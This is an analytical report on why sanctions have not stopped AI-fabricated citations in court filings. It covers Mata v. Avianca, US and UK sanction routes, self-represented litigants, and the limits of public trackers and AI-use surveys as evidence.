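# Why penalties on users have not stopped AI fabrications in court filings

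## How invented citations reach courts and how courts punish them

An AI fabrication, which many people call a hallucination, is content that an AI tool has invented and someone presents as real. In court filings, it is usually a decision that no court issued or a quotation that no judge wrote. Since 2023, courts in several countries have fined people for filing such material, dismissed their cases and reported lawyers to their regulators. Known cases have still multiplied. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public list of court decisions on the subject, contained 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026. Vaquill, a company that analysed the list, found 2,184 there in October.

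Lawyers in common-law countries argue largely from precedent, meaning earlier courts' decisions in similar disputes, some of which bind the court hearing the case. In a brief, the written argument that a party files, the lawyer therefore backs each statement of law with a citation. For example, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" directs the reader to volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, page 1339, for a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The judge and the opposing lawyer can use a citation to look up the decision and check whether it supports the argument.

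ChatGPT invented the Varghese decision, and the volume and page cited for it belong to a different case from a different court. A reader who cannot find such a decision cannot tell immediately whether the citation has a typing error, the decision is unpublished, or it does not exist. Ruling out the first two possibilities takes time, which the opponent's client pays for and the judge takes from other cases. The filing lawyer's client may also lose the chance to rely on real precedents. Invented decisions can spread, too. A law librarian recalls in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) that when a judge attached the text of Varghese to a ruling as a warning, both major legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first added it as case law with working links. The companies removed the text within days.

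### Mata v. Avianca

That ruling was *Mata v. Avianca*, decided by the Southern District of New York on 22 June 2023, the first such case to attract wide attention. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs injuries on international flights. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz, who did the work, practised only in state courts and was not admitted to the federal one, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than twenty-five years, signed and filed the papers.

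Schwartz wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the treaty's time limit. The firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had heard about from the press and his family and took for a kind of "super search engine". *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tool like ChatGPT predicts the next plausible piece of text and is not a database of verified decisions. Schwartz first asked for the argument, and the answer contained no cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT generated descriptions of decisions that do not exist. Schwartz quoted from these without having the full text of any decision. LoDuca checked the draft for style, read none of the authorities and filed it on 1 March.

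Avianca's lawyers tried to look the cases up. In a five-page reply on 15 March, they wrote that they could not find most of them and listed seven by name. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither withdrew the filing. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, also searched for the cases and could not find several of them. In April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca got extra time by falsely telling the court that he was on vacation. On 25 April, LoDuca and Schwartz filed what they presented as the decisions or excerpts from them, except for one they said they could not locate. Castel later described the legal analysis in one of them, Varghese, as "gibberish". It opens with a claim over one man's death, then discusses another man who missed a flight because of overbooking. Schwartz did not admit that the cases came from ChatGPT until 25 May, three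 weeks after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished.

Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty, for which the two lawyers and their firm were jointly liable. He wrote that the amount was enough to deter these lawyers and others, and no more than deterrence required. He also ordered the lawyers to write to their client and to each judge named as the author of an invented opinion.

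The court punished the lawyers for the cover-up at least as much as for the fabrication. Castel remarked that the record would "look quite different" had they owned up in March or April, and Restrepo and colleagues think the outcome depended on the lawyers' persistence in defending the citations. That is mostly right, though Castel also found that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing the first filing without making any inquiry. A lawyer looking to *Mata* for guidance could still conclude that the serious danger is in defending a fabrication, and that a prompt confession would bring little punishment.

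Charlotin counts ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented authorities in the *Mata* filings. One of the fabricated authorities is *Varghese*, an invented case. A false quotation attributes made-up words to a real decision, as the text of *Varghese* does with the Supreme Court's ruling in *El Al v. Tseng*. A misrepresented authority is a real decision cited for a point that is not in it. *Varghese* cites *In re Rimstat* on a point about bankruptcy, but that decision is about punishing lawyers for misconduct.

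These errors differ in how hard they are to catch. A reader can catch an invented case by looking it up, but has to search the real decision to catch a false quotation, and read and understand it to catch a misrepresented authority. Misrepresentation also long predates chatbots, so finding it in a brief is weak evidence that AI was involved. Castel cited a 2013 appeal ruling that admonished a lawyer for using ellipses to change what a court had held.

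### The routes to punishment

American federal courts punish invented citations mainly under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Judge Castel held that an invented opinion is not existing law, so relying on one can breach the rule. The penalty, called a sanction, can be a reprimand, compulsory training, a fine or a referral to disciplinary authorities.

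*Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) traces how judges' discretion under this rule has changed. From 1938, judges had to find bad faith before they could sanction lawyers, and they rarely punished anyone. A 1983 amendment made sanctions compulsory and introduced an objective standard of reasonableness for lawyers' conduct. Critics objected that this discouraged lawyers from making novel arguments. In 1993 the Supreme Court made sanctions discretionary again and limited them to what deterrence requires.

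The 1993 text also gave careless filers two protections. If the opposing party asks for sanctions, the filer can avoid them by withdrawing or correcting the paper within 21 days. That grace period does not apply when judges act on their own initiative, but several federal appeals courts, including the one above Castel's, then require conduct close to contempt of court, which in New York means proof of bad faith. A New York lawyer who files an invented case through honest carelessness and withdraws it promptly may therefore face no Rule 11 sanction. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), a judge of Castel's court declined to impose sanctions over invented cases because there was no bad faith. Rodriguez proposes removing both protections for AI fabrications.

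When no party has asked for sanctions, a judge considering them usually begins with an order to show cause, which directs a person to explain why the court should not impose a sanction. The Southern District of New York's *Order to Show Cause* (2023), addressed to Schwartz, identified the conduct in question, including the non-existent cases and a false notarisation, named the legal powers the judge might use, and set a hearing for 8 June. The procedure gives the accused notice and a chance to answer before a judge who may be accuser, fact-finder and sentencer at once.

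Courts also have an inherent power, independent of Rule 11, to punish abuse of their proceedings. Using it requires a finding of bad faith, and Castel named it as an alternative basis for the *Mata* penalty. A separate federal statute makes lawyers pay the extra costs when they prolong a case unreasonably and vexatiously. Castel declined to use it because delay was not among the harms the fake cases caused.

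A costs order makes the offender pay the other side's expenses. Under Rule 11 an American judge can award them only if the other side asks, and Avianca's lawyers did not. The sums can far exceed the *Mata* penalty. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. English courts can make a "wasted costs" order, which requires lawyers to personally pay costs caused by their own improper conduct. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* reports that a judge made one in the *Ayinde* litigation after five fictitious cases turned up in a claim, and referred the lawyers to their regulators. He could not establish that AI was the source. In the High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two senior judges listed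 striking out a case among the available sanctions but decided against contempt proceedings for the lawyers before them, New Law Journal (2025) reports.

Bar discipline puts a lawyer's licence to practise at risk. Restrepo and colleagues connect AI fabrications to a lawyer's duties of competence, diligence, candour and supervision. On their reading, a lawyer who unknowingly files an invented case has failed in competence and diligence. It becomes a failure of candour if the lawyer learns, or has strong reason to suspect, that the case is false and continues to rely on it.

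The Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer on 24 November 2026, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). The lawyer had cited four invented cases and, when a federal judge asked for copies, sent 1,395 pages that did not include them. This led to a $7,500 penalty, none of which the lawyer had paid by the time of the disciplinary hearing. But the complaint covered five client matters, one of which had led to a $625,000 malpractice judgment, so the suspension is weak evidence of how severely courts punish invented citations alone.

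### People without lawyers

Self-represented litigants ("pro se" in American usage) have no law licence to lose, so they are not subject to bar discipline. Rule 11 still applies to them because its text covers an "unrepresented party", and the judge in *Obi v. Cook County* (2026) repeated that going without a lawyer does not exempt a litigant from the rule.

Judges use that power unevenly. In *Prescott v. Beall* (2025), a federal judge refused to order the payment that the other side wanted. The judge credited the litigant's openness about using AI and acknowledged that such a tool is tempting to someone in an unfamiliar court. In *Dineen Shibata v Kotchka*, the Arizona Court of Appeals struck the false citations from a litigant's brief after a show-cause hearing, where the litigant testified to not having read the free guidance on the court's website. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on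 AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York's state judges were not imposing large fines on non-lawyers either. Other judges have been harsher. A California appeal court ordered a married couple to pay their opponents' legal fees, according to California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026). In Ohio, a federal judge dismissed a disability claim, added a $1,500 penalty and restricted the claimant's future filings, though Law360's *Noting AI Fabrications, Other Issues, Judge Sanctions Pro Se Disability Claimant* (2025) reports that repeated failures to appear also counted.

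According to UNC Law Library, self-represented litigants accounted for about 60% of the American cases on Charlotin's list in June 2026. Courts cannot threaten these litigants with the loss of a legal career.

### What a deterrent needs

Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is needed to "deter repetition of the conduct or comparable conduct by others similarly situated". This covers both specific deterrence, the effect of a penalty on the later conduct of the person punished, and general deterrence, its effect on everyone else. Castel thought Schwartz and LoDuca were sincerely remorseful and unlikely to offend again, so the $5,000 penalty served mainly as general deterrence. People outside the courts also expected the publicity to warn others off. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about Charlotin's list, the programmer Willison (2025) recalled hoping in 2023 that the story would "inoculate"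 lawyers against the same mistake, and called that assumption naive.

In *Does Criminal Law Deter?*, Robinson and Darley (2004) accept that having a system of punishment deters crime, but doubt that adjusting the rules within it adds much. Potential offenders often do not know the rule or cannot recall it when they act. Those who know and remember it may still expect to gain more than they lose, because punishment is rare. In the American figures that Robinson and Darley compiled for the years around 2000, convictions amounted to about 1.3% of offences.

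A penalty can deter people from filing invented citations only if they know that what they are doing risks the penalty and think the penalty likely enough to matter. Knowing the law is not enough to meet the first condition. Any lawyer knows not to cite a case that does not exist, but Schwartz testified that he "never thought it could be made up". Judge Castel did not believe him about the weeks after Avianca's reply. Still, a lawyer who does believe that when filing will not connect the fine with the brief, however large the fine is. The second condition fails when people know the risk but expect nobody to check, so spending hours on verification seems worse than risking the penalty.

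The findings on crime may apply only partly to lawyers, who know the rules of court, file under their own names and have reputations to protect. These things should make them easier to deter than most people. Self-represented litigants have fewer of these reasons for caution, and many may never have heard of *Mata*.

The number of known cases cannot by itself show whether the penalties worked. Let N be the number of filings prepared with AI in a year, p the share of them that contain a fabrication, and d the share of those fabrications that someone notices and a court records. The yearly count is then N × p × d. If N grew tenfold while p halved and d stayed the same, the count would rise fivefold. Even a fall in p would not show that the penalties worked, since better AI tools could cause it without any penalties. A test of the penalties therefore has to compare p with what it would have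 been without them.

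## What the public trackers count and what they miss

Most published figures for that yearly count come from Charlotin's list, which scholars, journalists and judges quote. Vaquill notes that in February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit cited Charlotin's figure of 239 cases involving American lawyers. The list is good evidence that courts found far more AI fabrications in 2025 than in 2024, and more again in 2026. It is much weaker evidence of how many people file them, because a fabrication reaches the list only if someone notices it, a court writes about it, and Charlotin or one of his contributors finds the decision.

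### What gets a case on to Charlotin's list

Damien Charlotin is a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches in Paris. He began the list in April 2025, after realising during a discussion of language models' limits that there was little data on fabrications (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He added every entry from 2023 and 2024, including *Mata*, retrospectively.

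To list a case, Charlotin requires that a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material an AI tool had invented, and that it discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark. An opponent's allegation alone is not enough, though he makes some exceptions at his discretion. Some entries have little support. In *Warfield v. W.N. Morehouse Truck Line* (2025), a federal court in Tennessee noted the defendant's complaint about non-existent citations but imposed no sanction, and dismissed the case because it had no jurisdiction over the defendant. Charlotin took one of the oldest entries, from Manchester in May 2023, from a report in the Law Society Gazette, and it is unclear whether there was a formal decision.

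Most entries now concern self-represented litigants, and a few concern experts or judges, but people often read the total as a number of punished lawyers. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, for example, attributed all 129 cases then on the list to lawyers. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), which carries figures from April 2026, counts 16 judges among 1,345 entries. In one such case, Colombia's Supreme Court quashed an order in which a judge had relied on two false quotations. Many entries also involve no punishment. Of the 50 entries from 4 to 17 November 2025 in an earlier copy of Charlotin's list, 21 show no consequence for the filer and 11 show only a warning.

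Some entries contain no invented case. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) counts 2,203 matters on the list in October 2026, of which 933 involve a real authority cited for something it does not support. Many, but not all, of those 933 also contain fabrications. In *Matter of Matos* (2025), a New York court publicly censured a lawyer over three misrepresented decisions, and the entry includes no fabricated case and no identified AI tool. A count of AI fabrications would need to exclude such entries.

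For each entry, Charlotin lists the court, the date, the type of party, the AI tool, the kinds and number of errors, the outcome and any sum of money. Anyone can download the whole list as a spreadsheet. The column for the tool is the least informative. Vaquill found that among 587 entries for American lawyers, 321 are marked "Implied", meaning that AI use is an inference, 145 are marked "Unidentified", and only 117 name a tool.

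When a brief cites a wholly fictional case with a plausible name and quotations, it is usually reasonable to infer that AI produced it, because such citations were rare before chatbots. But *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points to a made-up citation that a federal court in Puerto Rico discussed in 2009. It also reports more than ten human typing errors in appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, including a citation to volume 216 of a law report for a case in volume 276. A few of the list's "implied" entries may be mistakes of this sort.

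Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags information. He asks readers to send him decisions and credits those who do. One contributor, Jesse Schaefer, supplied eight of the 50 November entries, all from American courts. Another, Courtready, supplied two, both from Quebec. Coverage therefore depends partly on where the volunteers look and on how much work Charlotin can keep up. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that he was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six by December, when he said that it was "really starting to feel a bit too much".

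Charlotin also has a commercial reason to want the problem to look large. He used the list to develop PelAIkan, an automated citation checker, and some entries link to its reports. The checker is free for three documents a month and has paid plans beyond that, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). There is little sign that this interest has distorted the count, since the inclusion rule is public and anyone can check an entry against the court's decision. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

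### Three other counts

Liu and colleagues at Princeton identified over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. They merged their own research with Charlotin's data, so the two totals agree partly because they share entries. They count individual filings, and one court matter can involve several. They also have separate categories, which Charlotin lacks, for citations that lead to a different real case and for wrong page numbers within the right case.

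Liu, Stammbach and Henderson write in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that fabricated citations are appearing "at an accelerating rate". Their chart of the trend is cumulative, so the line cannot fall, even in a year when courts found fewer fabrications. To check the claim, a reader has to see whether the line is getting steeper.

The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list for the United Kingdom, with looser criteria for inclusion. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, includes confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors as well as related false citations, and warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. The total counts research entries and may exceed the number of judgments. Lee knew of two or three cases in February 2025. In *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, Lee (2026) reported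 76 on 3 September 2026, and the total reached 100 on 28 October.

Lee's breakdown by court suggests that the count depends heavily on which courts publish their judgments. The Employment Tribunal accounts for 24% of entries and the High Court for 17%, but the County Court for only 5%. The County Court hears most civil claims in England and Wales but publishes few of its judgments, so we can infer little from its small share about what people file there.

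The two main American legal databases, Lexis and Westlaw, put a warning on decisions that discuss or cite false authorities, so searching for the warning gives a rough count of those decisions. UNC Law Library reports the results for 5 June 2026, along with the American entries on Charlotin's list at the start of that month.

| Early June 2026 | Federal | State and territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
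| Charlotin, US entries | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis, decisions with a notice | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw, decisions with a notice | 645 | 152 | 797 |

For state courts, the count depends heavily on who compiles it. Westlaw has fewer than half as many state rulings as Charlotin, but about 90% as many federal ones. Part of the reason may be that readers can send Charlotin a state ruling even if no commercial database carries it.

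The notices are also a poor basis for measuring a trend. Westlaw changed its wording in spring 2026, and the UNC article's librarian author found out only because an automatic search alert stopped working. Lexis was replacing its notice too, and users could not yet search for the new text. Anyone who kept searching for the old wording could have seen a fall in new cases that had nothing to do with courts or lawyers. The notices also differ between the two services, since Westlaw's describes the citations as "likely generated by AI tools", while the new one on Lexis calls them unverifiable and does not mention AI.

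If the compilers published how many decisions their lists share, researchers could estimate how many decisions all the lists miss. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way from two rounds of trapping, multiplying the sizes of the two samples and dividing by the overlap. If 600 federal decisions were both on Lexis and on Charlotin's list, the estimated total would be 673 × 720 / 600, or about 808. The method assumes that the two samples are independent, but these are not. Charlotin's entry for *Montgomery v. AFL-CIO*, for example, quotes an editor's note about invalid citations, which suggests that someone used a database's warning to find or check the case. When the same decisions are easy for everyone to find, the estimate is too low. It would also leave out fabrications that no court had written about.

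### Fabrications that leave no decision, and the delay for those that do

A court can catch an invented citation without producing anything that a tracker could list. The judge may ignore the citation or address it orally at a hearing. Under Rule 11, a filer has 21 days to withdraw a paper after the opponent objects, and doing so can end the matter before a judge rules on it. The filers who correct their mistakes fastest are therefore among the least likely to appear in the data.

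According to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026), Oliver Roberts has proposed that courts report AI-related sanctions to the Administrative Office, which collects statistics on the American federal courts. These reports would include sanctions that no database lists, but would leave out warnings and the many decisions that impose no consequence.

Coverage also varies by country. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there. Comparing two countries' totals is therefore unsafe, since the one with more cases may just have more searchable courts. The United States accounted for 324 of 486 cases in late October 2025 (Cronkite News, 2025) and, by Vaquill's count, 1,492 of 2,184 a year later. Its share was about two-thirds both times, so the list cannot have grown mainly because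 Charlotin extended it to new countries.

Even a complete list of decisions would lag behind what people file. In *Mata*, almost four months passed between the filing of the invented cases and the penalty, and other cases take longer. Charlotin listed *Lnu v. Bondi* based on an order to show cause from 4 November 2025. The appeals court did not sanction the lawyers until 3 June 2026, when the case had become *Lnu v. Blanche*. It fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The case falls in 2025 if dated by the order but in 2026 if dated by the sanction, and the brief at issue was filed before either.

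If a large fine in June persuaded every lawyer in the country to check citations from then on, courts would still be issuing decisions months later about briefs filed before the fine. A rise in the count just after a well-known penalty is therefore no evidence that the penalty failed.

### What the totals show over time

The list has grown quickly since Charlotin started it.

| Date | Cases on the list | Reported by |
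|---|---|---|
| About the end of May 2025 | 129 | The Decoder |
| Late October 2025 | 486 | Cronkite News |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| April 2026 | 1,345 | *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |
| Later in October 2026 | 2,203 | Demir |
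| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

These totals grow because courts issue new decisions and because Charlotin finds old ones, which is called backfill. Demir's October total of 2,203 includes 1,264 cases from 2026, which leaves 939 from earlier years. The list held only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 227 older cases between then and October, or 15% of all the cases he added in that period.

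Subtracting one total from a later one thus overstates the number of new cases. The newest figures are also too low. About a quarter of the decisions from 2025 and earlier that are now on Charlotin's list were not yet on it at the end of 2025. The undercount is probably largest for recent months, because contributors and databases have had the least time to pick up those decisions.

Comparing decisions by date is fairer than comparing the tracker's totals. About 90% of the 712 cases at the end of 2025 came from that year, according to Bloomberg Government, so around 70 were older. Robert gives quarterly figures for 2026 that add up to 1,390 by 23 November, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Even if all the older cases Charlotin added in 2026 were decided in 2025, that year had at most about 870 decisions. The number of decisions rose by around 60% from 2025 to 2026, with five weeks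 of the year still to come. Comparing only the totals would set 1,622 additions in 2026 against the 712 cases collected before, and wrongly suggest that the number had more than doubled.

Vaquill's yearly figures for American lawyers show the same slowdown in growth. There were 4 entries for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to early October. Entries rose almost fifteenfold in 2025 and 74% in 2026, with nearly three months of 2026 not yet counted. Backfill and changes in coverage can't explain increases this large. Courts are finding many more of these cases than they did in 2024, though part of the increase may come from courts looking harder.

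The number of cases appears to have fallen during 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November, a drop from about five a day to about two. The latest figure is the least reliable, since Charlotin will find more decisions from October and November. The third quarter is only 19% lower than the first, and that difference is smaller than the share of cases missing from the list at the end of 2025.

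Some evidence still suggests that the fall is real. The first three quarters of 2026 now total 1,273 cases. Demir's October count for the whole year, which presumably included some October decisions, was 1,264. Charlotin has therefore added at least nine cases to those quarters since then, and probably a few dozen at most. At that rate, backfill would not lift the third quarter back to the level of the first. But Charlotin may also be searching less. The list grew by about five cases a day between early June and 10 October, and by 3.4 a day from then to 23 November. Either fewer decisions or less searching could explain that slowdown. Recounting the same quarters in mid-2027 would help show whether the fall is real.

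Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better AI models and tools. That is plausible, but the quarterly figures would also fall if penalties had made people more careful, or if judges had stopped bothering to write about invented citations.

The trackers are almost no help in estimating how many fabrications people file. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) suggests that the known cases are "a drop in the ocean" of American litigation, and that the number would probably stay relatively small even with the undetected ones included. The lists cannot support the claim about undetected cases. Assuming Charlotin found every decision, the 1,390 cases from 2026 would imply about 2,800 filings with fabrications if courts noticed and wrote about half of them, or 139,000 if they noticed and wrote about one in a hundred.

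## How much of the rise comes from more people using AI

Courts impose penalties to lower the share of AI-assisted filings that contain a fabrication. The yearly count of incidents also depends on the number of AI-assisted filings and the share of fabrications that courts record. The count can therefore rise even if penalties make fabrications less common in those filings.

Suppose people submit 10,000 AI-assisted court filings in a year, 2% of them contain a fabrication, and courts record a tenth of those. A tracker that included every recorded case would gain 20 incidents. If filings then grow to 100,000 a year while well-publicised fines cut the fabrication rate to 1%, the tracker would gain 100 incidents a year, compared with 200 without the fines.

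Growth in use can also raise p, the average fabrication rate, because first-time users may fabricate more often than experienced ones. Say experienced users file 1,000 papers a year, and news of sanctions cuts their rate from 1% to 0.5%. First-time users then file another 4,000 papers at a rate of 2%, which would have been 3% without that news. The average rate rises from 1% to 1.7%, even though the sanctions made both groups more careful.

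No court counts AI-assisted filings, so researchers estimate their growth from surveys of lawyers, records of people who sue without a lawyer, and software that detects AI-written text.

### Lawyers' use of AI

Estimates of how many lawyers use AI at any one time vary widely between surveys, so it is safer to compare editions of the same survey. According to the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026), the share of Texan lawyers using AI rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026. Legal research was the most common use, reported by 53% of those who used AI.

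LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) summarises a longer series of surveys by the legal software company 8am. The share of respondents using general AI tools such as ChatGPT for work was 27% in the 2024 edition, 31% in 2025 and 69% in 2026. 8am collected the 2026 answers in September and October 2025, so the jump happened before 2026. The sample is useful here because 83% of respondents worked alone or in firms of two to five lawyers, though about a quarter were paralegals. Between the last two editions, the share of general-tool users who used the tools for research rose from 46% to 58%, which raised the share of all respondents doing so from about 14% to 40%.

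Most of these people began using AI without instruction. In the same survey, 54% said their firm offered no training on responsible use and had no plans to, and only 9% said their firm actively enforced a written policy.

Lawyers are also using AI more often. The share of law firm attorneys who used it at least three times a week rose from 27% in 2025 to 47% in 2026, according to Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026).

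Other surveys show how uncertain the level of AI use is. The Federal Bar Association found that only 21% of legal professionals used AI in their practice in 2024, according to *Will AI hold up in court?* by the Fortune journalist Roberts (2025). A 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites found that 54% of lawyers at private firms used AI, far above 8am's 31% for that year. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports that 83% of the lawyers who responded used AI at work by June 2026. People interested in AI are probably more willing to answer surveys about it, and the surveys define use differently. Still, the two series that go back to 2024 both imply that the number of lawyers using AI has grown two- to threefold.

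### People who sue without a lawyer

No comparable survey series covers self-represented litigants, but federal courts record who files without a lawyer. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. For almost two decades, about 11% of cases had a self-represented party. The share reached 14.5% in fiscal year 2024, which ended that September, and 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The number of such cases had averaged about 23,000 a year, but rose to 27,370 in fiscal 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives 29,323 for fiscal 2026 as of May. Even if that count runs to the end of May, eight months into the fiscal year, the pace is about 6% faster than in 2025.

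Almost all the growth in self-represented litigants comes from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court. The number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. The increase is concentrated in cases where drafting the first document is much of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit claims. Shah and Levy found essentially no increase in patent or securities fraud cases. One new plaintiff, a software engineering manager named Zhong, drafted and filed complaints with his son in early 2025. Zhong, who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training, told Law360 that AI was "a game changer" (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*).

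It is harder to prove that AI caused the increase because, as Shah and Levy acknowledge, everyone with an internet connection gained access to each new model at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) used prisoners as a partial substitute because they have much less access to chatbots. They compared changes in self-representation among prisoners and other litigants across 89 federal districts. By fiscal 2025, the gap between the two groups had changed by 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after adjusting for a trend that had begun earlier.

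Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy ignored older causes of self-representation, such as the economy. The prisoner comparison does not fully answer this, because a downturn that leaves people unable to afford a lawyer would hardly affect prisoners' petitions. But the share of self-represented cases stayed flat through the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, so the economy is an unlikely explanation for such a sharp rise now.

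A rise in self-represented cases matters here only if the people filing them use AI. To measure AI use, Shah and Levy randomly selected 200 federal complaints, the documents that open lawsuits, from each year since 2019 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The flagged share then rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026.

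Georgetown Law calls detection software a suspect research method. Pangram flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which is good evidence that false alarms are rare but does not show how much AI text it missed. The 3.5% and 10.5% figures also represent only seven and 21 complaints. The Georgetown response wrongly describes all the documents as self-represented filings. The sample includes lawyers' complaints and probably too few from people without lawyers. A complaint mainly sets out facts, so AI text in one does not show that anybody used AI to find precedents.

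Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked only at self-represented complaints in civil rights and certain other statutory cases. The net share flagged as AI-like was 13.9% among complaints written since generative AI became widespread and not on a standard form. Cohen-Sasson used a different method, comparing features of writing style with a baseline from before generative AI, but got a figure in the same range.

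Cases also have more docket entries on average than they did before AI. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases averaged 23.3 entries in their first 180 days, up from 16.9, according to Shah and Levy. In cases where both sides had lawyers, the average rose from 18.2 to 22.5. These entries include court orders as well as the parties' filings, so the increase only roughly measures how many more chances people have to cite an invented case.

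Most of the extra lawsuits seem to come from people new to suing without a lawyer. Shah and Levy matched filers by surname and found only a small increase in repeat filing by people who were already doing so. If that result holds when they match full names, newcomers are a large part of the self-represented group, and they cannot have learned from earlier sanctions of their own.

All these figures concern federal courts. Lou and Shin (2026) report in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that roughly three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in state courts each year involve at least one self-represented party. Shah and Levy expected AI to have had a larger effect in state courts, because fees are lower and the rules for complaints are looser, but they had not yet measured it.

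### Who appears on Charlotin's list

The American split of about 60% self-represented litigants to 40% lawyers has barely changed since people began publishing figures.

| American incidents | Self-represented | Lawyers | Lawyers' share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list in late October 2025 (Cronkite News) | 189 | 128 | 40% |
| Decided in 2025 (Langham) | 308 | 208 | 40% |
| Decided in 2026, to 27 July (Langham) | 405 | 256 | 39% |
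| On the list in October 2026 (Vaquill) | 885 | 587 | 40% |

The middle rows come from Langham (2026), *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, an article for the Maryland State Bar Association, and the last row comes from Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026). On Langham's figures, the self-represented share grew slightly from 2025 to 2026. But Vaquill's October total has roughly 250 more American cases than Langham's July total, and about 105 of those (42%) involved lawyers, which suggests that the lawyers' share is rising instead. Differences this small could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues, who keep a partly separate list, found both groups growing steadily.

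The 60/40 split understates the difference in rates. In fiscal 2025 there were about 247,000 federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, and 41,490 of them had a self-represented party. About two-thirds of American incidents occur in federal courts. If that holds for both groups, there were about five incidents per thousand self-represented cases in 2025. Lawyers, who appear in nearly all the cases, had about 0.6 per thousand. The comparison is rough because Charlotin's count includes prisoners and the case totals do not, but correcting for that would leave most of the eightfold gap. As more people sue without lawyers, courts should therefore expect more incidents per case even if nobody becomes less careful.

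The lawyers on the list are mostly from small practices. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn downloaded Charlotin's American entries on 9 October 2025. She kept those that involved lawyers or paralegals and removed a duplicate and two entries that were actually about self-represented litigants, which left 114 cases decided between June 2023 and 7 October 2025. She read the court orders to identify each firm and looked up its size. Some small practices have no website, and she sometimes had to guess from a name like "Law Office of Jane Smith" that a lawyer worked alone.

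The 114 cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Of these, 65 were solo practices and 51 had two to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. Only 11 firms had more. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, half of which involved ChatGPT.

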